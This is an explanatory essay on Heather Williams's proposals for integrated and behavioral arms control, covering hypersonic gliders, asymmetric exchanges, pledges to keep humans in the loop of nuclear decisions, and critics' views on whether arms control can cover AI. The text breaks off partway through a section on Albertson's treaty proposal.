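# Heather Williams's Integrated Arms Control and Its Inclusion of AI

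## Arms control by treaty, and Williams's first proposals for changing it

Integrated arms control is a proposal to negotiate military restraint across nuclear, conventional and newer technologies, including AI, with more parties and looser formats than the treaties the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War. Rebecca Hersman, Heather Williams and Suzanne Claeys set it out in January 2022 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Some of the thinking behind it comes from Williams's earlier work at King's College London on the narrower problem of how rivals can bargain over weapons when they no longer own the same kinds.

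### What arms control is for

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control broadly, as roughly any military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Such cooperation can produce disarmament, but it need not. Two rivals who exchange data on their missiles or install a hotline are practising arms control even if they scrap no weapons. In *Challenges Technologies Pose to U.S.-Russia Arms Control*, a Fletcher Security Review interview from her years at King's, Williams insisted on the distinction between arms control and disarmament, and described arms control as a tool for learning about an adversary's arsenal and reducing risk.

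Arms control usually aims for strategic stability, in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up their forces (arms race stability). Cameron (2025) explains that, in the traditional view, both rest on mutual vulnerability. If each side's weapons would survive an attack and could still devastate the attacker, a frightened leader loses little by waiting, and neither side gains anything from a few hundred extra missiles. *Understanding Hypersonic Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2021) attributes a broader concept of strategic stability to Williams, one that also includes the idea that legally binding, widely practised agreements help promote cooperation over competition.

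It is unclear whether governments really negotiated for the sake of stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three purposes (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that policymakers have tended to pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Cameron goes further, arguing that in the arms talks of the 1970s the United States used the language of stability while trying to cap the Soviet lead in numbers and keep its own lead in high technology free of limits. If so, ceilings that were equal on paper already had unequal effects, and openly trading one kind of advantage for another is less novel than it sounds.

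### New START and its end

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), concluded in 2010, is a simple example of the classical model. It had two parties, the United States and Russia, and covered one class of weapon, long-range nuclear arms. Williams summarises its terms in CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START*, written just before the treaty lapsed. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty also had extensive provisions for verification, which is how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Inspectors visited bases, the two governments exchanged data about their forces and missile tests, and a joint commission met twice a year. These arrangements depend on weapons that inspectors can count and on two parties with roughly comparable arsenals.

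Russia halted the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin later offered to keep observing the numerical limits informally for a year after the treaty ended, though without inspections or other transparency measures. The treaty, which was the last bilateral nuclear arms control agreement between the two countries, expired on 5 February 2026.

Bad relations explain a good deal of this, but better relations would not have solved the problem of China. Williams reports, using counts by two research groups, that since 2010 China has increased its intercontinental missiles by 88 percent and its intermediate-range ballistic missiles by 635 percent, while the American intercontinental force shrank by 11 percent. The percentages make the Chinese build-up look somewhat larger than it is, because it started from a low base: Aarten, a researcher at the Netherlands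 Defence Academy, put the whole Chinese arsenal at around 300 warheads in 2020. Still, China's missile forces are clearly growing, and a treaty that binds only Washington and Moscow does not limit them.

The parties also cannot simply add China as a third signatory. Aarten reports that China said its force was an order of magnitude smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that the larger powers should cut first. A common ceiling below American and Russian stocks but above China's would require the United States and Russia to cut while giving China a legal right to expand its arsenal.

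Newer weapons also strain the model. A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle into the upper atmosphere, where it separates and glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Ballistic missiles can be faster, but they follow a predictable arc, which missile defences depend on. A glider can manoeuvre, so its path is harder to predict. It also leaves little time to decide how to respond. The Arms Control Association cites an estimate that a missile travelling at ten times the speed of sound would cut response time to about six minutes between adversaries within 1,000 kilometres of each other.

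According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fitting Hypersonic Weapons into the Nuclear Arms Control Regime*, New START did not explicitly restrict boost-glide weapons, and the omission was intentional. Russia accepted that its Avangard glider counted because the treaty already covered the missile that carried it. The United States argued that boost-glide weapons fell outside the numerical limits because they do not follow a ballistic path for most of their flight. This disagreement matters because uncounted gliders could threaten the missiles that the treaty did count. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, shows that if American gliders reach the accuracy their designers intend, they could destroy missile silos with conventional warheads about as well as nuclear-armed ballistic missiles do.

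### Trading unlike for unlike

Williams wrote her doctorate at King's on US–Russia arms control from 1968 to 2010. She taught there until 2022 and now directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at CSIS, according to her CSIS profile page, *Heather Williams*. In the Fletcher interview, she already doubted that the US Senate would ratify another treaty, and she expected the future to lie in "asymmetric exchanges and confidence-building measures".

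In an asymmetric exchange, each side limits a different capability instead of accepting equal limits on the same one. Williams developed the idea in *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability* (2019), a *Journal of Strategic Studies* article about how states might limit hypersonic glide vehicles. Of the three proposals from the article that the Arms Control Association describes, the most conventional is a cap on the number of gliders in each country's arsenal, modeled on New START. The least demanding is for China, Russia and the United States to hold military-to-military talks and demonstrate their systems to one another. This would not limit the weapons, but it might make a launch easier to understand.

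Williams calls the third proposal "adaptive asymmetric limits." In the example given, the United States and Russia would each accept a ceiling of 1,000 nuclear warheads on 600 delivery vehicles. Gliders, long-range missiles and bombers, and the shorter-range "nonstrategic" nuclear weapons that New START left out would all count toward the same total. A country could add gliders, but once it reached the ceiling it would have to offset each one with a cut elsewhere in its nuclear forces.

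To use invented numbers, suppose Russia has filled its 600 places, 30 of them with gliders, and wants 50 gliders.

1. It must first retire 20 other delivery vehicles, perhaps old silo-based missiles or short-range nuclear systems. That is what it gives up, along with the freedom to add gliders on top of everything else it owns.
2. In return it gets 20 more weapons of the kind it trusts to penetrate American missile defences. This is worth a lot to Moscow. Putin has said that Russia began work on hypersonic weapons because the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.
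3. The United States gives up numerical equality in gliders and accepts that Russia will have more of them.
4. What it gains is a Russian total that cannot rise, and a total that for the first time takes in the nonstrategic weapons that worry its allies. It can fill its own 600 places differently, with submarine-launched missiles for instance, and need not build gliders just to match.

An equal limit on gliders alone would do much worse. A low limit would make Russia give up its answer to American missile defences while those defences stayed in place, so Russia would have no reason to sign, and a high limit would restrain nobody. Either way, the two sides would be counting different things, because Russia's Avangard is a nuclear weapon of intercontinental range, whereas the American programmes of the time were conventional and mostly regional. The adaptive version partly shares this last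 problem. The Arms Control Association's summary does not distinguish between nuclear and conventional gliders, and if both count, Washington would have to retire nuclear launchers to make room for conventional weapons, which American negotiators had spent years arguing against.

The sharpest criticism comes from Lee (2022), in *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, who cites Williams's article as an example of work that assumes almost any agreement would help. Lee thinks numerical limits don't address the danger. Countries are unlikely to buy hypersonic weapons in bulk, because each Army missile costs an estimated $106 million, compared with little more than $1 million for a cruise missile. They also don't need many, because the weapons are most dangerous at the start of a war, when a handful could knock out air defences and command posts and open the way for slower weapons. Lee would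 prefer limits based on range, with severe limits on short-range systems, which make a quick grab for territory more rewarding. Long-range gliders such as Avangard would not be limited, and may even be stabilising because they assure Moscow that it could retaliate.

This objection seems right about the simple cap, and it also weakens the case for the adaptive scheme. A country allowed to replace 20 ageing missiles with 20 gliders would probably improve its options for a first strike. The scheme protects arms race stability, since the total stays fixed, but does rather little for crisis stability. Lee's alternative would also have trouble attracting signatories. China's DF-17, with a range the Arms Control Association gives as 1,800 to 2,500 kilometres, is a regional weapon of the sort Lee finds most destabilising. Lee concedes that Russia and China have little incentive to accept limits while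 American missile defence goes unaddressed. She suggests a new treaty restricting missile defences, which would also have to deal with the gliders already in Russian and Chinese arsenals. That would be a fully asymmetric exchange, with limits on missile defences traded for limits on gliders. The obstacle she sees is domestic, since such a treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate.

### From gliders to cyber and AI

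Williams treated gliders as part of a wider problem. "Strategic stability no longer rests solely in the nuclear realm," she wrote in the 2019 article, adding that states will compete wherever they think they have an edge. King's College London's *Arms Control*, the web page of the research project that followed, applies this to cyber weapons and AI. Two-party treaty formats are hard to apply to such technologies, so the project started from the purpose of arms control, strategic stability, and left the format open. Its central claim is that agreements on emerging technology are possible if they cross domains, with a state accepting a limit in one field in return for a limit in another. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the work, which includes a database of arms control recommendations and was to lead to a paper identifying possible exchanges.

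Non-nuclear technologies affect nuclear risk mainly through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect attack, inform leaders and transmit nuclear orders. Williams (2020), in *Remaining relevant*, borrows a scenario from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment to show how a non-nuclear technology could set off a nuclear crisis. One state launches a cyberattack on another's satellites to hamper its conventional forces, but the satellites also serve its nuclear command. The victim cannot tell which function the attacker was targeting, has to consider that a nuclear strike may be next, and may launch its nuclear weapons while it still can. Limits on warheads do not address this risk.

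In that paper, Williams notes the worry that machine learning will speed up war and leave leaders less time to decide. She also argues that software able to find patterns and anomalies in masses of intelligence could reduce misperception and give leaders more time in a crisis. She says AI's effect depends on the application. That position is reasonable but inconvenient for negotiators, who would have to restrict some uses of a technology while allowing closely related ones.

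The programme's practical advice on AI was more modest than a trade. In written evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, Favaro and Williams (2021) reported a survey in which 61 experts scored a shortlist of technologies for their effect on a crisis and the barriers to developing them. The list included hypersonic missiles, AI-powered cyber operations and AI for surveillance. The experts rated technologies that distort information, such as deep fakes and the jamming or spoofing of satellites, as both the most consequential and the most likely to arrive. These are cheap, widely available and hard to count, so a ceiling like New START's would not work for them. Favaro and Williams recommended dialogue, information-sharing and politically binding confidence-building measures among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. They also wanted NATO members to commit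 to keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, meaning that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

Such a pledge is hardly asymmetric, since everyone who makes it promises the same thing. The difficulty may be in deciding how much of one thing to trade for another. The glider scheme treats one glider as equivalent to one launcher, but nobody has proposed a comparable rate between, say, a restraint on military AI and a number of missiles. BASIC (2024), a British security think tank, also expects future agreements to be asymmetric and to cut across domains, but warns that the number of actors, interests and weapon systems makes workable ones hard to identify.

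Williams was guarded about the prospects. According to the abstract of her 2021 talk for CISSM at the University of Maryland, *Is Arms Control for Emerging Technologies Possible?*, "arms control is least likely where it is most needed", because the technologies that most threaten stability are the ones states least want to give up while they are competing. From cases such as the Hague Conventions and the Washington Naval Treaty, she hypothesised that states accept limits on a new technology under two conditions: the agreement must bring economic benefits, and it must let them keep developing and testing the technology. A promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear use easily meets the second condition, because it leaves nearly all AI development untouched. It less clearly meets the first, since it saves nobody much money.

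## What integrated arms control proposes and how it includes AI

By 2021 Williams had a plan for trading concessions on different kinds of weapons and, separately, an undemanding pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launch. Integrated arms control is an attempt to combine such different measures in one national strategy.

Hersman, Williams and Claeys (2022), in *Integrated Arms Control in an Era of Strategic Competition*, accept that progress on arms control will be difficult. They argue that it becomes more useful as states compete harder, because it can reduce miscalculation, make forces more visible and hold down the cost of competing. They think the tools of arms control have to change.

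"Integrated" refers partly to the wider range of weapons, parties and formats, and partly to governments planning arms control together with deterrence. The authors think deterrence has drifted away from arms control. The name echoes "integrated deterrence", the Biden administration's plan to coordinate all the tools of national power across military domains, regions, agencies and allies.

Planning arms control and deterrence together means that a government first decides what forces it needs to deter its rivals, and only then decides what it can safely limit. Williams and her CSIS colleague Nicholas Adamopoulos set out this order in *Arms Control after Ukraine* (CSIS, December 2022), which applies the proposal to deterring Russia and China at once. They write that force planning has historically driven strategic arms agreements, not the other way around. This order answers the hawkish complaint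 that arms controllers give up security for written promises. But it also lets military planners claim any weapon before negotiators can offer to limit it, and planners who face two rivals may leave negotiators nothing to bargain with.

Hersman and her co-authors also expect governments to lose some of their control over verification. Under New START, officials collected and judged the evidence. Commercial satellite images and social media now let outsiders do both, which can expose a violation but also gives violators more ways to confuse the evidence. They devote a chapter to the digital information ecosystem and appendices to chemical weapons and Covid-19 disinformation, two subjects on which governments have publicly disputed basic facts. Their summary discusses AI in general terms, treating advanced technologies as a single challenge, while Williams's later papers are more specific.

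### What Ukraine changed

Williams and Adamopoulos wrote in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Much of their rethinking follows from the observation that most arms control theory developed around the fear of a war that starts by accident or misunderstanding, which hotlines, launch notifications and data exchanges are meant to address. Russia invaded deliberately. Putin may have overrated his own army and underrated Ukraine and NATO, but he did not misread what NATO cared about in the sense most theorists had in mind, and the invasion could not be blamed on a missing hotline. A leader who escalates on purpose has little use for tools against accidental escalation, and can even exploit the other side's fear of an accident. Williams and Adamopoulos conclude that Russia and China "do not want to reduce risks in certain scenarios."

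This seems right, and it is awkward for many of the paper's later recommendations, including those on AI. A promise to keep a human in the loop guards against a machine's error but not against a president who makes nuclear threats deliberately, because that president is the human in the loop.

Russia suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, violated the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and used chemical agents for assassinations. The authors still see value in arms control. They call it a "canary in the coal mine" because the violations were early evidence of Moscow's wider intentions, though such evidence helps only if other governments act on it. Putin's threats during the war in Ukraine also showed how useful nuclear weapons are to an autocrat bent on aggression, and the authors assume that Beijing was watching. During the same war, China held live-fire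 exercises in six areas around Taiwan. The authors warn that an agreement restraining only one of the two rivals could give the other an opening to seek superiority.

### Five questions and five priorities

Before Washington offers anything, Williams and Adamopoulos want it to settle five questions.

1. Why would the United States want arms control with Russia or China? The historical answer was to avoid nuclear war. Strengthening stability or reducing the risk of escalation would also do, but the purpose should come before the choice of weapons to limit.
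2. What should it cover? It could address crises or arms racing, and nuclear or non-nuclear capabilities. The harder problem is what the United States would give up. The authors see little "fat to trim" in an arsenal that has to deter two rivals.
3. Who should be at the table? This depends on whether Moscow and Beijing are acting together, which may itself change between peacetime and a crisis.
4. When should talks start? With Russia, not during the war in Ukraine, although the aftermath of a conflict has often been a good time for arms control.
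5. How could Washington draw the two in while also strengthening deterrence? The war might frighten governments as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. The authors also think neither rival can easily afford an arms race, since Russia must rebuild its army and China faces economic trouble after the pandemic.

The argument from cost has become less convincing for China, whose missile forces were still growing when Williams reviewed the figures for CSIS in 2026. It is more convincing for Russia, because Williams judged that practical difficulties made a massive Russian expansion of long-range missiles, submarines and bombers unlikely.

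The second question matters most for AI. If the United States has few weapons to spare, formal limits have to wait, leaving only measures that don't require giving up weapons. Williams and Adamopoulos argue that force posture constrains crisis communication and other informal steps less directly, so governments can pursue them separately. The proposal includes AI mainly through these informal steps.

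They then set five priorities. The most distinctive is to tailor arms control to each rival. Talks with Russia might concentrate on conventional forces and shorter-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. Talks with China might cover its growing long-range arsenal, its non-nuclear strategic weapons and emerging technologies, so AI would come up mostly there. They keep a three-way treaty as a distant aspiration, but insisting on one now would make progress with one rival depend on the other. They prefer parallel bilateral talks, each with its own format and timetable.

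In the short term, integrated arms control proposes reducing risk through measures such as codes of conduct, launch notifications and more openness about warhead storage. Some of this could go through the P5 Process, a dialogue among the five nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Negotiators and inspectors would be trained during this period. The proposal also calls for Washington to consult allies early, so that a deal with an adversary does not damage its credibility with them, and to keep modernising its nuclear forces.

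The remaining priority is to compete in emerging technologies while exploring limits on them. AI-enabled and hypersonic weapons had played no major part in Ukraine by late 2022, and Williams and Adamopoulos note that nobody fully understood their military value. A government that doesn't fully understand a technology's military value will not give up the whole technology, but it may still rule out particular uses, as the human-in-the-loop pledge does.

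The proposed agreements range from formal treaties to informal commitments. The most formal is a US–Russian successor to New START with a single cap on all warheads, including tactical ones. A three-way version with China might follow in the early 2030s if China's arsenal kept growing. Meanwhile, Washington could work with China, bilaterally or through the P5, to ensure that a human is always in the loop in nuclear decisions and launch command. Less formally, the three powers could promise not to mount cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command or on certain critical infrastructure. The proposals also include rules of the road for contested regions and for the information ecosystem, to slow crises down. With New START gone, any early progress would have to come from the informal measures.

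### Behavioral arms control

Williams developed the informal options with Ulrich Kühn, who heads research on arms control and emerging technologies at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Kühn and Williams (2023) judged that traditional arms control had broken down altogether. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) write that "Classical nuclear arms control is dead" and propose replacing it, at least for now, with behavioral arms control. This means informal restraint on the military actions that can lead to escalation, rather than limits on capabilities. They base it on informality, responsibility and what they call multidimensionality.

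For Kühn and Williams, informality means joint or unilateral declarations instead of treaties. Their model is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives at the end of the Cold War, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts to tactical nuclear weapons. The cuts were unequal and did not need ratification, so the model is a looser form of Williams's earlier idea of asymmetric exchange. Declarations also avoid the US Senate, where Kühn and Williams expect partisanship to block almost any treaty.

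Responsibility here means refraining from conduct that most governments consider destabilising. The rules would govern activities such as exercises and deployments in sensitive areas. A precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave American and Soviet naval commanders safety rules for close encounters. Multidimensionality means that the rules cover more than nuclear weapons and that countries other than the largest powers, particularly those in East Asia and the Global South, help to write them.

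AI is one reason Kühn and Williams want a new approach. It has both civilian and military uses, and they doubt that it lends itself to the kind of regulation classical arms control pursued. Inspectors can count silos, but counting military AI is harder because similar software may sort medical scans or targets. A rule about conduct avoids this problem. A state doesn't have to disclose what AI it has in order to promise that it won't hand certain decisions to AI, but the promise then gives other states no way to check compliance.

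Proponents of integrated arms control most want to attract China, and their case that this is possible is fairly good. Beijing refuses verifiable limits on its nuclear forces, but behavioral arms control does not start by requiring them. China takes part in more than a dozen multilateral regimes on disarmament, arms control and nonproliferation while staying out of bilateral agreements that limit particular weapons, so it objects to some formats and topics more than to arms control as such. China and Russia already notify each other of missile launches. Chinese and American officials met on arms control in November 2023, and AI's role in nuclear weapons was reportedly on the agenda. Arms control could also bring China prestige. Cold War summits let Washington and Moscow show the world that they were responsible great powers, and a China that wants to speak for the Global South might like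 the same chance.

The difficulty is who decides what counts as responsible. Kühn and Williams acknowledge that the United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives, and they cite research finding that informal institutions constrain the powerful less than formal ones do. China holds that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management", which Kühn and Williams interpret as a complaint about American naval patrols near its coast. Beijing may therefore see a rule for avoiding collisions at sea, which looks neutral in Washington, as permission for the patrols to continue.

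They add doubts of their own. China may not be interested, and its security interests often directly oppose American ones. South Korea and Australia may fear that Beijing will use the talks to split them from Washington. Countries in the Global South may feel that the great powers are pressing them to take sides. Writing before the 2024 election, they also warn that Donald Trump's return could fundamentally change American policy.

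Williams's own work on Ukraine raises a more basic problem. Behavioral arms control assumes that most leaders will eventually recognise certain actions as too dangerous because they risk misperception or inadvertent escalation. But according to her 2022 argument, Moscow and Beijing sometimes want to preserve those risks. Kühn and Williams partly answer this by pointing out that even during the Ukraine war, Russia has not attacked NATO and NATO has not openly joined the fighting, so both sides still share some interest in avoiding nuclear war. That shared interest supports rules against the few actions that could start one, but it gives less reason to expect restraint in the threats and exercises that states use for coercion.

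### A larger arsenal and a meeting of presidents

When New START ended, Williams proposed combining informal restraint with a tougher military policy. In February 2026, she argued in a CSIS piece that the United States should diversify its nuclear forces and probably enlarge them, though not massively. It could load more warheads onto existing missiles, which one former Pentagon official thought would roughly double the number deployed. It could buy new weapons for regional use, or more bombers and submarines than planned. Or it could keep its nuclear plans unchanged and spend on conventional forces instead, but she thought this risked unsettling allies and tempting them to build their own nuclear weapons.

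Senator Ed Markey warned that if the United States exceeded the treaty's limits, Russia would do the same and China would use it as an excuse to build more. Williams replies that Russia and China have expanded their arsenals since 2010 while the United States has not. This record shows that American restraint failed to prevent their build-ups, but it doesn't rule out Markey's concern that American expansion would add to them.

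In the diplomatic half of the policy, Williams proposed that Trump, Putin and Xi meet and commit to hotlines, to a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and to the NPT. China has avoided any dialogue that hints at arms control, but she thought the prestige of a meeting of heads of state might tempt Xi. She also wanted Washington to publish more data on Russian and Chinese nuclear activity and press other countries to hold the two accountable. Publicly exposing rivals while inviting them to a summit could easily spoil the appeal to prestige.

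By November such a meeting was a real prospect. Williams (2026), in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, urged Washington to use it to lay the groundwork for three-way arms control, promote transparency and "out-compete Beijing and Moscow in nuclear diplomacy." The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a meeting discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin’s First Trilateral Meeting* (2026). Their governments are to discuss nuclear risk reduction, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

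Williams has become more interested in three-way diplomacy since 2022, when she and Adamopoulos preferred parallel talks. The two positions are compatible, because they objected to making everything wait for a binding three-way treaty, and a joint pledge by three presidents is much less than that. Neither the 2024 paper with Kühn nor the February 2026 commentary uses the phrase "integrated arms control", but they still include its ideas of several parties, informal formats and non-nuclear technologies. The February commentary also repeats the 2022 wording about arms control that works "in tandem with deterrence".

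### The measures that concern AI

AI is a small part of these proposals. Kühn and Williams also suggest launch notifications between Washington and Beijing, talks on nuclear doctrine, limits on producing material for bombs, and a pledge not to test weapons that travel through low orbit to strike from unexpected directions. The AI measures in Williams's work from 2021 to 2026 are few enough to fit in a short table.

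| Measure | Who would adopt it | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a human in the loop in nuclear decisions | NATO members | Favaro and Williams, 2021 |
| Human in the loop in nuclear decisions and launch command | United States and China, or the five recognised nuclear powers | Williams and Adamopoulos, 2022 |
| No acceptance of handing certain nuclear command decisions to powerful AI without human oversight | United States and China | Kühn and Williams, 2024 |
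| Guidelines for responsible military use of AI, building on existing declarations | Any willing state | Kühn and Williams, 2024 |
| Human in the loop in nuclear decisions, as a pledge by heads of state | United States, Russia and China | Williams for CSIS, 2026 |

Most of these are versions of the same promise, but the 2024 wording on delegation differs. A human-in-the-loop pledge most clearly covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons. NC3 involves many earlier decisions, such as whether a radar signal is a missile and what to tell the president about it. A rule against delegating "certain" command decisions could cover some of those. But it is also weaker in that it calls for human oversight, and a person can oversee a system without making each decision. Kühn and Williams do not specify which decisions they mean, so negotiators would have to.

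Only the guidelines on responsible use extend beyond nuclear weapons. Kühn and Williams point to principles that NATO adopted in 2021 and to a US political declaration on military AI and autonomy. Almost 50 states, including some that are not close US allies, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2023. Kühn and Williams treat it mainly as a foundation for talks with China. None of the measures in the table would cap the number or power of military AI systems.

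One reasonable argument for starting so narrowly is that a machine that starts a nuclear war by mistake serves nobody's strategy, so even governments that manipulate risk have some cause to rule it out. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, raises the possibility that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain have more potential than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. But Kühn and Williams insist that behavioral measures should impose meaningful constraints, not merely symbolic ones. If no nuclear power intends to let a machine decide on launch, it is hard to see how a bare human-in-the-loop pledge would meet that standard, and the vaguer rule on delegation may be more valuable.

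The proposed ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command often appears beside these measures, but it is a separate commitment. It restricts what a state does to another state's nuclear forces, whereas a human-in-the-loop pledge restricts what a state does with its own. The ban therefore addresses the danger in Acton's scenario, where an attack on satellites for conventional military reasons looks like the prelude to a nuclear strike. In 2024 Kühn and Williams also wanted to discourage attacks on early-warning satellites early in a crisis, and cyberattacks on ports, power grids and hospitals. AI may make such attacks easier to mount, but the pledge would apply equally to attacks planned and carried out without AI.

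## Other views on whether arms control can cover AI

Williams's AI measures assume that agreements between rivals can restrain AI at all, and that the decision to use nuclear weapons is the right place to begin. Other writers dispute both assumptions. Most of them address the general question without mentioning Williams, but *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli 2024) cites her 2019 article on gliders, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues 2025) cites Kühn and Williams on behavioral arms control. None of these writers discusses integrated arms control by name, so this section has to take Williams's answers from texts she wrote for other purposes.

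### AI as the wrong thing to limit

The most hostile case comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published in July. They think that anyone who treats AI as a class of weapons makes a "category error". Arms control counts things and caps them. AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over what goes into it: chips, chip factories, energy and talent. The same model can help a lawyer and a hacker on the same day, and an inspector would find nothing changed in between. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, after a conversation with one of them. That is no reason to think it wrong.)

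They also expect a treaty to bind only the United States, because American institutions would enforce it at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members ignored it. China trails in advanced models and hardware, so a rule that slowed everybody would help it catch up. They cite the Treaty of Versailles as a precedent, since Germany violated it while the other powers knew and did nothing. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the inputs through strict export controls, which they think could preserve an American advantage for five to ten years.

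The claim about China's motives is mostly assertion. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a Chinese strategic community worried that new technologies entangle military domains and create new risks. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 was the first to give a chapter to governing space, cyberspace and AI. But a government can sincerely hold that worry and also hope that the rules will slow its rival, so Jiang's account does not refute the claim.

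Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that export controls leak too. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. But leaks do less harm to export controls than to a treaty, because controls that stop most chips still slow China down, whereas a treaty partner that hides computing power gains an edge over the side that complied.

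Kühn and Williams share the doubt that AI can be counted, and their rules for conduct answer the objection that applying arms control to AI is a category error. A human-in-the-loop pledge also doesn't slow anyone's research, so it gives a country that is behind no extra time to catch up.

It does not solve the problem of cheating, because other navies can see how a ship behaves but not the software in a command bunker. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, note that an adversary probably could not see whether a country was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command.

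How much this matters depends on what a country would gain by cheating. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop. If China made the same promise and secretly automated its launch decisions, the world would be more dangerous, but the United States would have given up nothing by making its own promise. The objection is stronger against more demanding rules. If AI were limited in intelligence or targeting, the side that complied would lose a real advantage, and none of Williams's AI measures includes a way to check compliance.

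### Limiting uses while the competition continues

Scharre and Lamberth agree with most of what Dodge and Hochberg say about the technology. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and think a promise of "no AI" in war would be as hopeless as a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization". But states of that era regulated particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, and some of the rules held. A general ban on a general-purpose technology is unworkable, but states may still be able to restrict particular uses. This seems to me the best reply to the category-error argument, though it was published almost four years before that argument.

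In their survey of past agreements, they consider whether states wanted restraint, given a weapon's military value and its horror, and whether restraint was feasible. Feasibility depended on a clear line between what was allowed and what wasn't, whether states could comply and see whether others were complying, and how many countries were needed. Complete bans, like the one on blinding lasers, did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. States tried to limit what bombers and submarines could attack without banning them, and those limits collapsed in wartime. The complicated agreements that worked were often between Washington and Moscow and governed peacetime forces.

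This is awkward for Williams because the 2024 proposal by Kühn and Williams on delegating command decisions to AI doesn't specify its scope. The proposal could restrain more than a rule that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but it lacks that rule's clear line.

Péczeli, a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research, applies the same approach to a wider set of technologies. She would let states go on competing but limit the most destabilising uses. She would use formal treaties for hypersonic weapons and missile defences, where negotiators can count systems or exchange deployment plans, and mostly informal tools for AI and cyber weapons. Her examples include a promise not to mount cyber operations against nuclear forces or their command systems, which states would enforce by threatening to respond in kind. She also suggests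 a working group of the five recognised nuclear powers and a list of risk-reduction measures from which each government could choose those it can accept.

Williams would reject little in Péczeli's argument. Both plan arms control alongside deterrence and want to protect nuclear command from cyberattack. They differ more on how to organize talks. Williams and Adamopoulos preferred separate talks with each rival, while Péczeli considers a broad set of proposals that Russia and China could both join, partly because China might feel less direct pressure in a group.

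Péczeli also counts export controls as arms control, and would apply them to training data, trained models and specialised hardware for military uses. Williams's AI measures include nothing like this. Including export controls brings Péczeli somewhat closer to Dodge and Hochberg. She treats arms control as partly competitive, which makes room for export controls, but they fit oddly with her closing description of it as military cooperation among adversaries, since China does not cooperate in an embargo against it.

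She is franker than most advocates about the odds. The great powers distrust one another, and few governments want to negotiate restraint in technologies from which they expect to gain. By her account the conditions for arms control have been largely missing for fifteen years. To see what might restore them she turns to the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, one of the cases Williams had used in 2021. Williams inferred that states accept limits when they save money and can keep developing the technology. Péczeli draws some further lessons:

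- **Limits often record decisions that governments have already made.** Tight budgets had already curbed shipbuilding in the United States, Britain and Japan. The easiest agreements today would therefore cover things a state has already renounced.
- **Production capacity affects bargaining.** Rivals are more likely to negotiate once they doubt that they can outbuild the other side. Russia and China can expand their nuclear forces quickly, while the United States leads in advanced chips.
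- **Competition can move elsewhere.** When the treaty capped battleships and aircraft carriers, navies competed in auxiliary ships.

The human-in-the-loop pledge fits the first lesson well, at least for Washington. Péczeli's reasoning also answers the complaint that such a pledge is only symbolic. She argues that writing an existing policy into an agreement can stigmatise the alternative and discourage others from trying it. That is plausible, though she gives no example of this happening with AI.

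The contrast between warheads and chips seems like a possible basis for the cross-domain trade Williams was looking for at King's. Péczeli does not propose such a trade, and she warns that voters and legislators would dislike building up an advantage only to bargain it away. Williams has not specified what the terms would be.

### A binding treaty that leaves AI out

Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, draws a different conclusion from the same unproductive fifteen years. He helped negotiate New START and is now deputy director of the Livermore centre where Péczeli works. In his view, governments and experts spent those years seeking fewer weapons, more participants and coverage of new threats, and achieved almost nothing. He would return to a treaty with modest aims.

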